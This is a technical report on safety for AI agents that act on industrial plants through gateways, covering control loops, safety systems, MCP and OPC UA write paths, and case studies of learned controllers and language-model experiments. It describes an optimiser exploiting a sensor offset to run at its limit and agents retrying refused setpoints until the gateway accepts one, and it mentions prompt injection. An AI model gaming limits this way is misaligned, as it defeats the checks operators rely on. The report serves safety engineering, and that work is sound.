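# Operational technology safety for AI agents acting through industrial gateways

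## How industrial plants are controlled, and what an AI agent changes

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, such as assembly lines, waterworks pumps, and the heating and ventilation of an office block. Its safety has long depended on fixed programs, trained operators and separate shutdown equipment. AI agents, a newer addition, use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools or control signals. An agent often reaches the control system through a gateway, which is software or hardware that translates, checks and records the agent's requests. Safety then depends on which commands the agent can send, what stops a harmful one, and what happens in the plant if one gets through.

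One example is a heated chemical reactor, a closed steel vessel with a stirrer, a feed pipe and an outer jacket that carries steam or cooling water. The liquid inside must be warmed before it will react, and the reaction then gives off heat of its own.

### Controllers, operator systems and the shutdown layer

A thermometer in the vessel, a controller and a steam valve form a control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes such loops in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The sensor (here the thermometer) sends a measurement to the controller, which compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and computes a command for the actuator (here the valve). If the setpoint is 80 °C and the reading is 76 °C, the controller opens the steam valve further. At 83 °C, it closes the valve and cools the vessel with water instead. Loops can also be nested, so that the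 reactor's temperature loop calculates the setpoint for a second loop that controls the jacket. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats one short cycle. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of language-model agents on real controllers, describes this cycle as a scan in three steps. The PLC reads sensor values and other data, evaluates its program using stored state and the operators' settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. The process's response supplies the inputs for the next scan. The named variables, such as the temperature, its setpoint and the valve opening, are called tags. Naming differs between makes of PLC, so the same pump command may be a readable symbol on one and a numbered register on another.

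The PLC's program also contains interlocks, which are rules that block or force an action while a specified plant condition holds. On the reactor, an interlock might keep the feed valve shut whenever the stirrer is off.

Larger plants add a supervisory layer. Refineries and chemical works usually use a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects their data. Each local controller runs its own part of the process. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does a similar job for equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines and power grids. A SCADA control centre polls its remote sites at fixed intervals (5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example) and sends new setpoints as needed. A small plant may have only a PLC that works with very little human involvement.

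Hazardous processes usually have a further layer, the safety instrumented system (SIS). It consists of separate sensors, logic and actuators that bring the plant to a safe state when it crosses a limit. For the reactor, this could be a second thermometer, a separate logic unit and a valve that cuts off the steam at 110 °C, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers traditionally kept the SIS physically and logically apart from the rest of the control system, so that a fault in one could not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate.

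Plant engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which runs from the machinery at level 0 to the company's business network at level 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use the model in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology to show where companies use or could use AI. The table follows their division and adds the reactor.

| Purdue level | Equipment | On the reactor | Examples of AI use |
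|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, steam valve, stirrer motor | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Temperature loop, interlocks | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA, DCS and operator screens for one process | The reactor operator's screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Batch schedule, temperature records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
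| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Customer orders, energy costs | Language models and agents for business processes |

The agencies place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a level 4 machine cannot connect directly to anything at level 2 or below. An agent that runs on the business network and adjusts a reactor crosses those boundaries. At the gateway, the plant owner permits that crossing and decides how much access to allow.

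### One command, from the model to the valve

Suppose an agent is assigned to shorten batch times, and its model outputs a command to raise the reactor's setpoint from 80 °C to 85 °C. At this stage the command is only text containing the name of a tool and the value 85.

Other software has to carry out the model's request, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models call external tools. Under the MCP specification, a server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines its parameters. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security review by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how a client library beside the model turns the request into a protocol message, the server matches the message to a registered tool, and the tool does the work.

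How work is split between the model and its tools affects which errors to expect. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025), an experiment with controlling machines in natural language, ordinary program code connects to the machine and reads and writes values. The language model interprets the user's request, picks the function and fills in its arguments. If the model confuses reactor 2 with reactor 3, correct code will still write 85 °C to the wrong vessel.

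The gateway comes next, and may be part of the MCP server or a separate program behind it. It converts the tool call into a write to one tag, and it can also reject the call. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a working example on a commercial air-handling plant of the type that supplies industrial dry rooms. Every command goes through a single write path, which checks in a fixed order whether the tag is on the list for that run, whether the value is within range, whether a person has written to the plant recently, and whether the change respects limits on its size and timing. If the command passes, the software writes the value and reads it back. It records all commands, including rejected ones.

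The gateway passes the write to an OPC UA server. OPC UA is a widely used standard for communicating with industrial equipment. The OPC Foundation, the body behind the standard, explains in *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) that a server presents a plant to its clients as an address space, a network of nodes that stand for real objects such as a temperature transmitter. Clients can read and write values on these nodes and call methods, which are functions of the machine. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains that each OPC UA method corresponds to a skill of the machine, which a language model can invoke through an MCP tool.

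For a write, the server can return an error if the user lacks permission, the data type is wrong or the value falls outside the server's permitted range. According to the OPC Foundation's definition of the write service, *5.11.4 Write*, a server sometimes passes the value to an intermediate system and cannot tell whether the device received it. The server should then return a separate "good" code, which means that it accepted the write without verifying it. Software that treats all "good" codes alike will not detect that the write is unverified.

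The protections of OPC UA may also end at this server. Control equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and much of it uses older protocols. Modbus is one of the most common, and its secure version appeared only in 2018 and still has few users, according to *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026). A connection that is encrypted as far as the OPC UA server can therefore continue unencrypted to the PLC.

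The PLC reads the new setpoint at its next scan, calculates that the vessel is five degrees too cold, and opens the steam valve unless an interlock blocks it. The valve takes a few seconds to move. The steam then heats the jacket, the vessel wall and finally the liquid, which can take many minutes in a large vessel.

An agent might report success because the server accepted the write, because the controller now holds the value, or because the liquid is at 85 °C. Zhou and colleagues distinguish these outcomes in their tests because a valid write may go to a variable that plays no part in the process, the control program may overwrite it, or it may be too weak to have a lasting effect. Reading the value back confirms that the controller stored it, but only measurements from the process can show whether anything physical happened.

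### Advice, setpoints and control logic

The harm the agent can do on this route depends on what it is allowed to change. An advisory agent has read access only. It might recommend 85 °C, and an operator decides whether to enter the figure. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest feeding such recommendations into a plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The danger is that an operator accepts bad advice, which becomes more likely as operators lose practice in running the plant by hand.

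An agent with setpoint authority writes target values itself, while the existing controllers still run the loops and the interlocks still apply. Calling a built-in machine function, such as "start drying cycle", also counts as setpoint authority if the controller's own program carries out the steps. The controllers and interlocks limit the agent's power, but only partly, because a controller will also drive the process towards a bad setpoint.

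An agent that can rewrite the PLC's program has much more authority, since it can delete the interlock that keeps the feed valve shut. It could also change how the program scales a temperature reading, which would make every check that uses the reading wrong. Many controllers have a key switch that physically guards against such changes, and NIST advises leaving the keys of PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect vendors to sell more devices with AI functions for engineering and modifying control. Where AI updates control logic, they want added points at which a person can intervene.

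Setpoint authority is the hardest of the three to judge. The agent acts without a person entering each value, and whether a value is harmless depends on the physics of the plant.

### Physical constraints on an agent's actions

A reactor responds to changes more slowly than office software does. An agent can see the result of a spreadsheet edit at once, but if it raises the reactor's temperature setpoint and checks the temperature thirty seconds later, it will find almost no change. If it takes this as a failure and raises the setpoint again, it adds more heat before the first increase has taken effect, and the temperature overshoots.

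Common software practices make this worse. The MCP specification encourages clients to pass error messages such as "value out of range" back to the model so it can correct itself and retry. This helps with a mistyped date, but on the reactor, an agent whose request for 95 °C is refused might try 94 °C, then 93 °C, until it reaches the highest temperature the gateway will accept. The NSA also points out that MCP does not itself ensure that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once. Sending "set to 85 °C" twice is harmless, but sending "raise by five degrees" twice leaves the setpoint at 90 °C instead of 85 °C.

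Some effects are irreversible. The reactor's jacket removes heat at a rate of about *UA*(*T* − *T*c), where *T* is the temperature of the liquid, *T*c is the temperature of the coolant, *A* is the area of the wall and *U* measures how well the wall conducts heat. Heat removal therefore rises linearly with the liquid's temperature, while the heat produced by the reaction rises roughly exponentially as long as reactants remain. Above some temperature, the reaction can produce heat faster than the jacket removes it, and the liquid keeps getting hotter by itself, which is called thermal runaway. Restoring the old setpoint then closes the steam valve and fully opens the cooling, but that may be too late to stop the runaway.

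Partial failures can't always be undone either. Suppose the agent sends two writes together, one to raise the temperature and one to keep more cooling water in reserve. An OPC UA server may process them in any order and carry out only one, and the client is responsible for rollback. If only the temperature write succeeds, the client can restore the old setpoint, but that doesn't remove the heat that has already entered the vessel.

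The same value can also be safe in one plant state and dangerous in another. A temperature of 85 °C may be harmless at the start of a batch, when the vessel holds only solvent, but may start a runaway reaction an hour later, when the liquid contains a large amount of unreacted feed. Even switching on the stirrer can be dangerous, depending on what happened before. If feed has collected in a layer while the stirrer was off, restarting it mixes everything at once, and the reaction can release its heat in a burst.

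Stopping is not always the cautious choice. Technicians can often restart a faulty machine on a computer network or take it offline, but NIST warns that rebooting is usually unacceptable in OT, where operators must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Cutting all power to the reactor in mid-batch would stop the cooling pump while the reaction went on making heat. The reactor's safe state is to have the steam off, the feed shut, the cooling on and the stirrer running. The same problem affects a gateway that fails closed, meaning that it refuses any action it cannot finish checking. Refusing a request to add heat is sensible, but refusing a request for cooling could be harmful. If the agent crashes, the controller keeps working towards the last setpoint it received.

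The last constraint is speed. A PLC that scans every 20 milliseconds completes 500 scans in the ten seconds that a language model might need to read its inputs and choose an action. A model that slow cannot run a fast pressure loop, but it can supervise a slow one, and a reactor's temperature may change slowly enough for that. Even then, the model's readings may be ten seconds old by the time it acts. If the feed valve opened during those ten seconds, the agent's command is based on a plant state that no longer exists, so any check on the command needs its own fresh readings, taken when the command is written.

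### What login rights and text filters leave open

Engineers distinguish functional safety from cybersecurity, and AI agents make the distinction more important. Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that handle it. The two can conflict when, for example, a strict login screen that would be good security on an office computer keeps an operator from the reactor's controls in an emergency. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

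OPC UA's security model covers the identity of clients, servers and users, and the integrity and confidentiality of their messages. These protections are necessary because an unauthorised person who can write to the reactor is dangerous whatever state the plant is in. Access control is less dependable in MCP, where the NSA found that authorisation is optional and that many implementations leave out authentication altogether.

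Suppose the plant has set up its security correctly. The agent has a valid account, the connection is encrypted, its role includes writing to the reactor's setpoint, and 85 °C is within the server's permitted range. The server accepts the write without checking how much unreacted feed is in the vessel. A fixed range does not help much, because an upper limit low enough for the most dangerous hour of the batch would prevent normal operation during the rest of it. A valid account also does not prove that an instruction is sound, because an agent misled by prompt injection still logs in under its own name. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, among the risks.

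Text filters examine a model's inputs or outputs. They may catch a user who asks outright how to blow up a reactor. But the command "Set the reactor to 85 °C" looks harmless, and its wording is the same whether it is sent at the start of a batch or an hour later. Determining whether it is safe at either time requires data from the plant's sensors.

Human approval has a related weakness. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. But if the confirmation box shows only the tool's name and the number 85, the operator has to know the state of the batch from elsewhere and judge it before it changes again. Approval can also go out of date, since the NSA warns that a server users have already approved can often change what it does without prompting them again.

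A useful check must therefore consider the proposed value together with current measurements, close to the time of the write. The write path in *Narrow and Deep* does this in part by considering recent human writes and how far the setpoint has already moved. Interlocks do more, but only for conditions that an engineer foresaw and programmed. The SIS uses its own sensors regardless of who sent the command, and it acts only when a measurement crosses its limit. In the example, that limit is 110 °C, so an hour at 95 °C could ruin the batch without triggering the SIS.

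## Learned controllers at Google data centres and an Aramco gas plant

Some AI agents already run industrial equipment without a person approving each command. In the cases that Google, Yokogawa and their partners have published, the AI is a learned controller, a program that reads a fixed list of sensor values and outputs a fixed list of numbers, such as temperature setpoints or valve positions. It is trained on plant data or in a simulator. It reads no text and cannot choose tools, so its safeguards are a useful baseline for judging the safeguards on a language-model agent.

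### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a data centre needs pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove it. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they also said that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the system could achieve similar energy savings without the manual work.

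The 2018 version adjusts the cooling settings itself. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system there acts as a gateway by checking the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

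Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software first applies uncertainty estimation. It calculates its confidence that each of billions of possible actions is a good one, and drops those with low confidence. A network trained on few examples of an unusual setting can be badly wrong about it, so this step keeps the system near conditions it was trained on. Two-layer verification then checks the chosen action in the cloud, against constraints written by the data centre's operators, and again on site, so the on-site limits still apply if the cloud software has a fault.

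Continuous monitoring checks for violations of the safety constraints while the AI is in control. Constant communication between the cloud and the physical plant is a separate mechanism, but the post does not specify how long a site waits after losing contact before it acts.

The remaining four mechanisms concern how the AI gives up control. If the AI violates a safety constraint, an automatic failover puts the system into a neutral state. A smooth transfer prevents sudden changes to the equipment during the failover. The rules and heuristics that normally run such a plant stay available as a backup, an arrangement that control engineers have formalised as the Simplex architecture. Human operators can also override the AI at any time.

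The post describes most of the eight safeguards in one line each and gives no count of failovers, overrides or rejected commands. Google also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. They measure efficiency as energy input per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. They credit the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. One operator said the system learned to take advantage of winter weather by producing colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

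Only Google reports these figures, and it compares the plants with their own past performance. Changes in weather, server load or maintenance could explain part of the difference, and the post doesn't describe how Google allowed for them. The percentages apply to cooling energy, which is only part of a data centre's electricity use.

### A controlled trial in two commercial buildings

A later trial with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, produced better evidence. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a controller called BCOOLER at two sites, a chiller plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At such plants, a fixed program called the Sequence of Operations normally controls which chillers, pumps and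 towers run and at what setpoints.

BCOOLER uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Luo and colleagues describe the core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), however, does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public description could also fit a system that only predicts and then optimises. This distinction makes little difference to the safeguards.

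The controller had twelve outputs. At one of the sites, these included the water temperature of each of three chillers (40 to 52 °F, or about 4 to 11 °C), the number of cooling towers running (one to three) and the flow through the condenser pumps (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute). Each continuous setting could change only in multiples of a fixed step.

Within these ranges, the team worked with Trane and the facility managers to define 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. Software can guarantee an action constraint, such as "chiller 1's setpoint must be at most 42 °F", by checking each command before sending it. Meeting an observation constraint, such as "the supply water must not exceed 45 °F over the coming period", depends on the weather, the building's occupants and how the plant responds, so nobody can guarantee it in advance.

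Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated candidate actions and eliminated the bad ones. Seven of the twelve outputs are continuous. Trying four values for each of them and every option for the other five gives 4<sup>7</sup> × 432 combinations, or about 7 million. The action constraints cut the number of candidates to around 100,000, few enough to score within the minute available for a decision.

Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained quantities over the next 15 minutes for each candidate. The ten had the same structure but different random starting weights, so the spread of their answers indicates how uncertain a prediction is. For an upper limit *u*, a candidate survived only if

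*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*,

where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* is the standard deviation across the networks and *α* was set to 1. Suppose the limit on the supply water is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.5 °F on average. With a standard deviation of 0.3 °F the action passes, because 44.8 is below the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.8 °F it fails. The more the networks disagree, the further an action has to stay from the limit.

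Among the actions that passed both sets of constraints, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it instead favoured promising actions with uncertain predictions, to collect varied training data. These small experiments ran on the plant itself, but they too were limited to actions that had passed both sets of constraints.

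A simple rule, rather than the networks, decided how many chillers to run. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so this decision requires forecasting much further than 15 minutes ahead. The team did not let BCOOLER control the order in which chillers take turns, because the effects of that order last for weeks.

The Sequence of Operations, a fixed control program, ran each site by default and served as the fallback. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building management system did not act on them until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the fixed program automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. The developers or Trane could also disable BCOOLER by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. The management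 system also ran safety checks and could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. With this fallback, a program that could run the plant took over from BCOOLER, whereas a gateway that only refuses a command leaves the last setpoints in force.

Luo and colleagues report that their early networks made accurate predictions that did not depend on the proposed actions. The networks had learned from records of the fixed program, which chose many of the same settings day after day, so the weather and the building's load were enough to predict energy use. A controller cannot use such a model to tell good actions from bad ones, and standard accuracy scores did not expose the fault. The team therefore compiled a few dozen relationships that engineers knew to hold, such as the effect of running one chiller instead of two at low load, and tested each new model against them before using it.

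Writing the constraints was also difficult. Facility managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every limit in advance in mathematical form. Some constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others prevented BCOOLER from doing things that the fixed program did, so the team relaxed them. Relaxing a limit is reasonable if it was too cautious, but someone has to know which limits protect the equipment and which are just habits.

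The paper presents a third problem as a success. At one site, the thermometer in the chillers read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45 °F. This saved energy and was harmless if the supply thermometer was correct. If it was reading low, the water was really at 47 °F and over the limit. An optimiser tends to push a reading to its limit, so an error in that sensor matters more than it did under the old program.

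To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and the fixed program for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. The fixed program was a strong baseline because preparing the sites for AI had included tuning it. The paper plots constraint violations for one site, where BCOOLER met its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the fixed program did.

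The alternating days make these numbers more convincing than Google's comparison with past performance, although all the authors worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane. The savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, when the machines were near full capacity and there was less to optimise. The trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so they included little of the weather in which a cooling failure would matter most. The team had no time to test its safeguards separately, so the trials don't show how much each one contributed.

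### Yokogawa's FKDPP in chemical and gas processing

Cooling water that is two degrees too warm makes a building uncomfortable, but a similar error in a chemical plant can spoil the product or create a hazard. Yokogawa, a Japanese manufacturer of control systems, has brought learned controllers into such plants. It developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) in 2018, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*.

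Factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP) is a form of reinforcement learning designed to learn a robust policy, or rule for choosing actions, from a limited number of trials, even with many sensors and valves. Dynamic policy programming improves the policy in steps that keep each new version close to the last. The kernel part estimates the value of an action from similar situations in the training data. The factorial part handles the actuators separately, because the number of combined valve settings would otherwise become unmanageable.

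Engineers specify the controller's goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores the results of its actions. Takamitsu Matsubara, a NAIST professor quoted in Yokogawa (2023), calls designing this function the key to reinforcement learning and wants it to incorporate knowledge of process control. A formula that rewarded saving steam but left out product quality would train a controller to sacrifice quality.

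The first plant was in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials (formerly part of JSR) purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Conventional automatic control had not managed to keep the liquid level stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible, so operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the project, drawing on a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

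According to Sakura, the team first built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers examined the controller's actions and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour or if the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the controller only recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS) by hand. It then operated the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the DCS alarms and interlocks still active. Operators could stop it and return to conventional control.

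The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The field test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all. Yokogawa reports that the controller kept the liquid level stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and that the same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant. It also reports that maintaining the level in this one column took 40% less steam than when operators controlled it manually. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, and Sakura reported in 2026 that it had operated for more than four years without problems related to the model.

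That is a long time for a controller to operate real valves, but the companies are the only source for the savings and the absence of problems. Their accounts omit how often operators switched the controller off or an interlock blocked one of its commands.

The larger deployment is at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. The plant's acid gas removal unit washes both out with a liquid containing amines, then heats the liquid with steam to drive the gases off so the amine can be reused. Circulating too little amine or steam leaves contaminants in the gas, while too much wastes energy. The right amount changes with the gas's composition and the weather.

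Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control this unit. Yokogawa trained the agents and evaluated their reliability on a simulator of the plant. It then integrated them with CENTUM VP, its DCS, to use the plant's existing safety functions. The company introduced the agents in three phases, extending their control section by section until they ran the unit's core process. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the interlocks stayed intact. Neither account lists the valves or setpoints the agents can change, or by how much they can change them.

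How well a controller learns from a simulator depends on the data used to build the simulator. A diagram in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025), a trade publication, shows an FKDPP development cycle in which deep learning builds a simulator from two years of process history and reinforcement learning then trains the controller in it. Two years of normal operation probably include few emergencies, so the simulator could be least accurate during one, when errors would do the most harm. BCOOLER's networks had a milder form of this problem when they learned from records in which the settings hardly varied. Interlocks don't depend on the simulator, which is a good reason to leave them unchanged.

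Yokogawa, the supplier, reports initial results from Fadhili of a 10% to 15% reduction in amine and steam use, around 5% less power use, a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions. Its announcement gives no baseline or measurement period, and Engineer Live repeats the same preliminary numbers. The announcement says a detailed evaluation was still under way, but no results from it appear to have become public by late 2026.

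The main news of 2026 was a new version of the CENTUM control system. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that this version, on sale from 19 November, includes AI functions as standard and supports AI control. A machine-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), describes the FKDPP model as a block inside the field control station, the controller that runs the plant's loops, and operators as watching it from their usual screens like any other loop. If this description is right, the AI no longer sends commands from outside through a gateway, so its limits have to be part of the controller's own program, with the safety instrumented system (SIS) as separate protection.

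### Why fixed outputs are easier to bound

Engineers could set firm limits on BCOOLER because they knew all twelve of its outputs before it started. They could specify a range and step size for each output, and software could check every command against those limits. The team retrained the networks every day, which changed the controller's output values but could not add new outputs. The controller made one decision every five minutes, so it could change any setting at most 288 times a day.

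A fixed list also makes testing easier. An engineer can hold the plant's state constant, change one setpoint by half a degree and check whether the predicted energy use moves in the right direction. Engineers can also test the whole controller over months of simulated operation, because a simulator can supply every number the controller reads and accept every number it writes.

A general language-model agent has no such list. It can call any available tool, with arguments it chooses, in any order and any number of times. If one of the tools edits controller programs, the agent's possible outputs include every program the controller will accept. No team could list and score them all in a minute. The agent's inputs are also harder to limit. Prompt injection can give a language model a new task, whereas a faulty thermometer can only mislead a learned controller about the task it already has.

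A gateway can recover part of this advantage. If it lets a language-model agent write to only twelve tags, within BCOOLER's ranges, step sizes and timing, the agent can directly send the plant only the commands that BCOOLER could. But even BCOOLER's developers could guarantee only the constraints on actions. They relied on ten networks to predict how each action would affect temperatures and flows, and on a measure of how far the predictions could be trusted. A language model that requests 85 °C provides no such prediction. The plant owner must get one from a separate model of the process, or set limits tight enough to be safe without it.

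## Experiments connecting language models to industrial equipment

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 describe experiments that connect language models, or the gateway software that would serve them, to industrial equipment. Two used laboratory or demonstration plants, one used a pair of bench heaters and a simulated copy, and two used only simulated equipment. None used a plant in commercial production. No experiment gave the agent a hostile goal, so the failures were ordinary mistakes.

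The papers differ in what the model sends to the equipment, and this affects which mistakes can reach the plant. The model may write a number directly to a tag or an actuator, call a skill (one of the machine's built-in functions), or write a new PLC program that runs only if an engineer installs it.

### Writing values directly

The most direct interface turns the read and write operations of an industrial protocol into tools. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP adapters of this kind for ten protocols and tests the ones for Modbus, OPC UA, and MQTT with Sparkplug B. MQTT is a messaging protocol in which devices publish data to a central server, the broker, which passes it on to the devices that subscribe to it. Sparkplug B gives these messages a fixed format for industrial data and commands.

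An agent could use these adapters to read sensors and write to registers that hold, for example, a valve position or a heater's power. In the tests, fixed scripts, not a language model, chose the actions and made 2,820 tool calls in 870 runs. Mocks (small programs that imitate plant equipment) answered the calls on the same computer. The results show whether the adapters handle requests correctly, but not which requests a model would make.

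All 480 normal runs succeeded, including those in which the adapter refused a write because writing was disabled. Another 210 runs contained deliberately bad requests, such as reading a register that did not exist or writing text to a numeric variable, and the adapters returned a usable error message every time. In one case, the adapter rejected a request to write 70,000 to a Modbus register, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. Software without a range check might keep only the lowest 16 bits and write 4,464.

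This check ensures that a value fits the register's number format, but it does little to protect the plant. If a register stores the reactor's setpoint in tenths of a degree, 85 °C is stored as 850, and the check would accept any setpoint up to 6,553.5 °C. Preventing unsafe setpoints requires a limit for each tag, based on what the equipment can withstand.

The team also restarted the mocks in the middle of a task. The Modbus and OPC UA adapters reconnected at the next call. The MQTT adapter was still disconnected one second after the restart in all ten of its trials, but it recovered when the team allowed three seconds. The agent's last command stays in force during such a gap.

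Xavier and colleagues also point out that every tool call runs with the same privileges and that the adapters keep no tamper-evident log. For real plants, they recommend separate permissions for each tool, a record of every write, secure connections, and human approval for safety-critical writes.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) let a language model choose the power for two small laboratory heaters to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. At each step, the model read both temperatures and set each heater to between 0 and 0.3 watts for the next 30 seconds.

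Two validators, also language-model agents, examined each proposal. One judged whether it would bring the average temperature closer to the target, and the other whether the power was within range. After a rejection, further agents revised the proposal. A line of code could test whether the power lies between 0 and the heaters' limit of 0.3 watts. Using a language model instead adds the risk of an error in its role description, and the published description for the power validator gives the upper limit as 30. The error may have had no effect, because the task prompt supplies the range separately and refers to a validation tool.

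In the general design, a conservative fallback controller or a human operator takes over when the agents run out of attempts. In the heater experiment, the software instead applied the best proposal available at that point, so repeated rejections by the validators did not necessarily stop an action.

The team compared GPT-3.5 with a PID controller, the standard method for control loops, which computes its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. On the real heaters, PID's average error was 0.76 degrees and GPT-3.5's was 1.03. In simulation, GPT-3.5's error was almost three times PID's (0.62 degrees against 0.21), although Vyas and Mercangöz call its performance similar. The other four language models, including GPT-4o, did worse than GPT-3.5 in simulation.

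Delay made the real heaters harder to control. The agents took 34 seconds on average, and up to 73, to settle on an action. The heaters kept running while the agents decided, so the temperatures no longer matched what the agents expected, which led to more revisions and longer delays. In simulation, the team could pause the heaters while the agents worked, and the average delay fell to about 12 seconds.

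The models also made physics mistakes. One proposal gave both heaters equal power, although one was already hotter, and another calculation ignored heat losses. In one comparison, the predicted temperature after 30 seconds was 3.3 degrees too high. Newer models would probably calculate better, but a validator that relies on the same model's physics can make the same mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that their equipment was small and slow, and that a cloud-hosted model adds unpredictable delays. They suggest that such agents may start as advisers to operators before they control a loop.

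The same framework did better at a task with a fixed set of choices. The researchers represented a plant as a finite state machine, a map of operating states and the permitted moves between them, and asked the model for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. They generated 20 random maps at each of ten sizes, for a total of 200, though the total given in the abstract is 180. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route on every map within five retries. A small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps, and retries often produced a route despite instructions to avoid it.

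The experiment involved no plant, and a standard search algorithm would find the shortest route every time. Each move was easy to check against the list, but a heater setting cannot be checked that way because its effect depends on the physics.

### Calling predefined skills

Skills bring some of that simplicity to real machines. On the reactor, the model might call "charge solvent" or "cool to 30 °C", and the skill's program would operate the valves in the right order.

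In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, agents ran a simulated factory modelled on a real demonstration line. The factory puts wooden blocks on plates and moves them around a six-sided conveyor to stations for assembly, inspection, recycling and delivery. The agents could move a plate, load it into a station, insert a block or start an inspection. They read a constantly updated list of plate positions, stocks and inspection results. Before each decision, a program removed physically impossible actions from the tool list, such as inspecting a plate that was not yet in the inspection station. This filter accounts for the plant's state, but it leaves unwise actions available if they are physically possible.

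The experiment compared three arrangements: a single agent controlling everything, a coordinator with a specialist agent for each station, and specialists that messaged each other directly. Each arrangement attempted each of nine production tasks ten times, for 270 runs in all. All runs used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. All three arrangements completed every run of the five simplest tasks.

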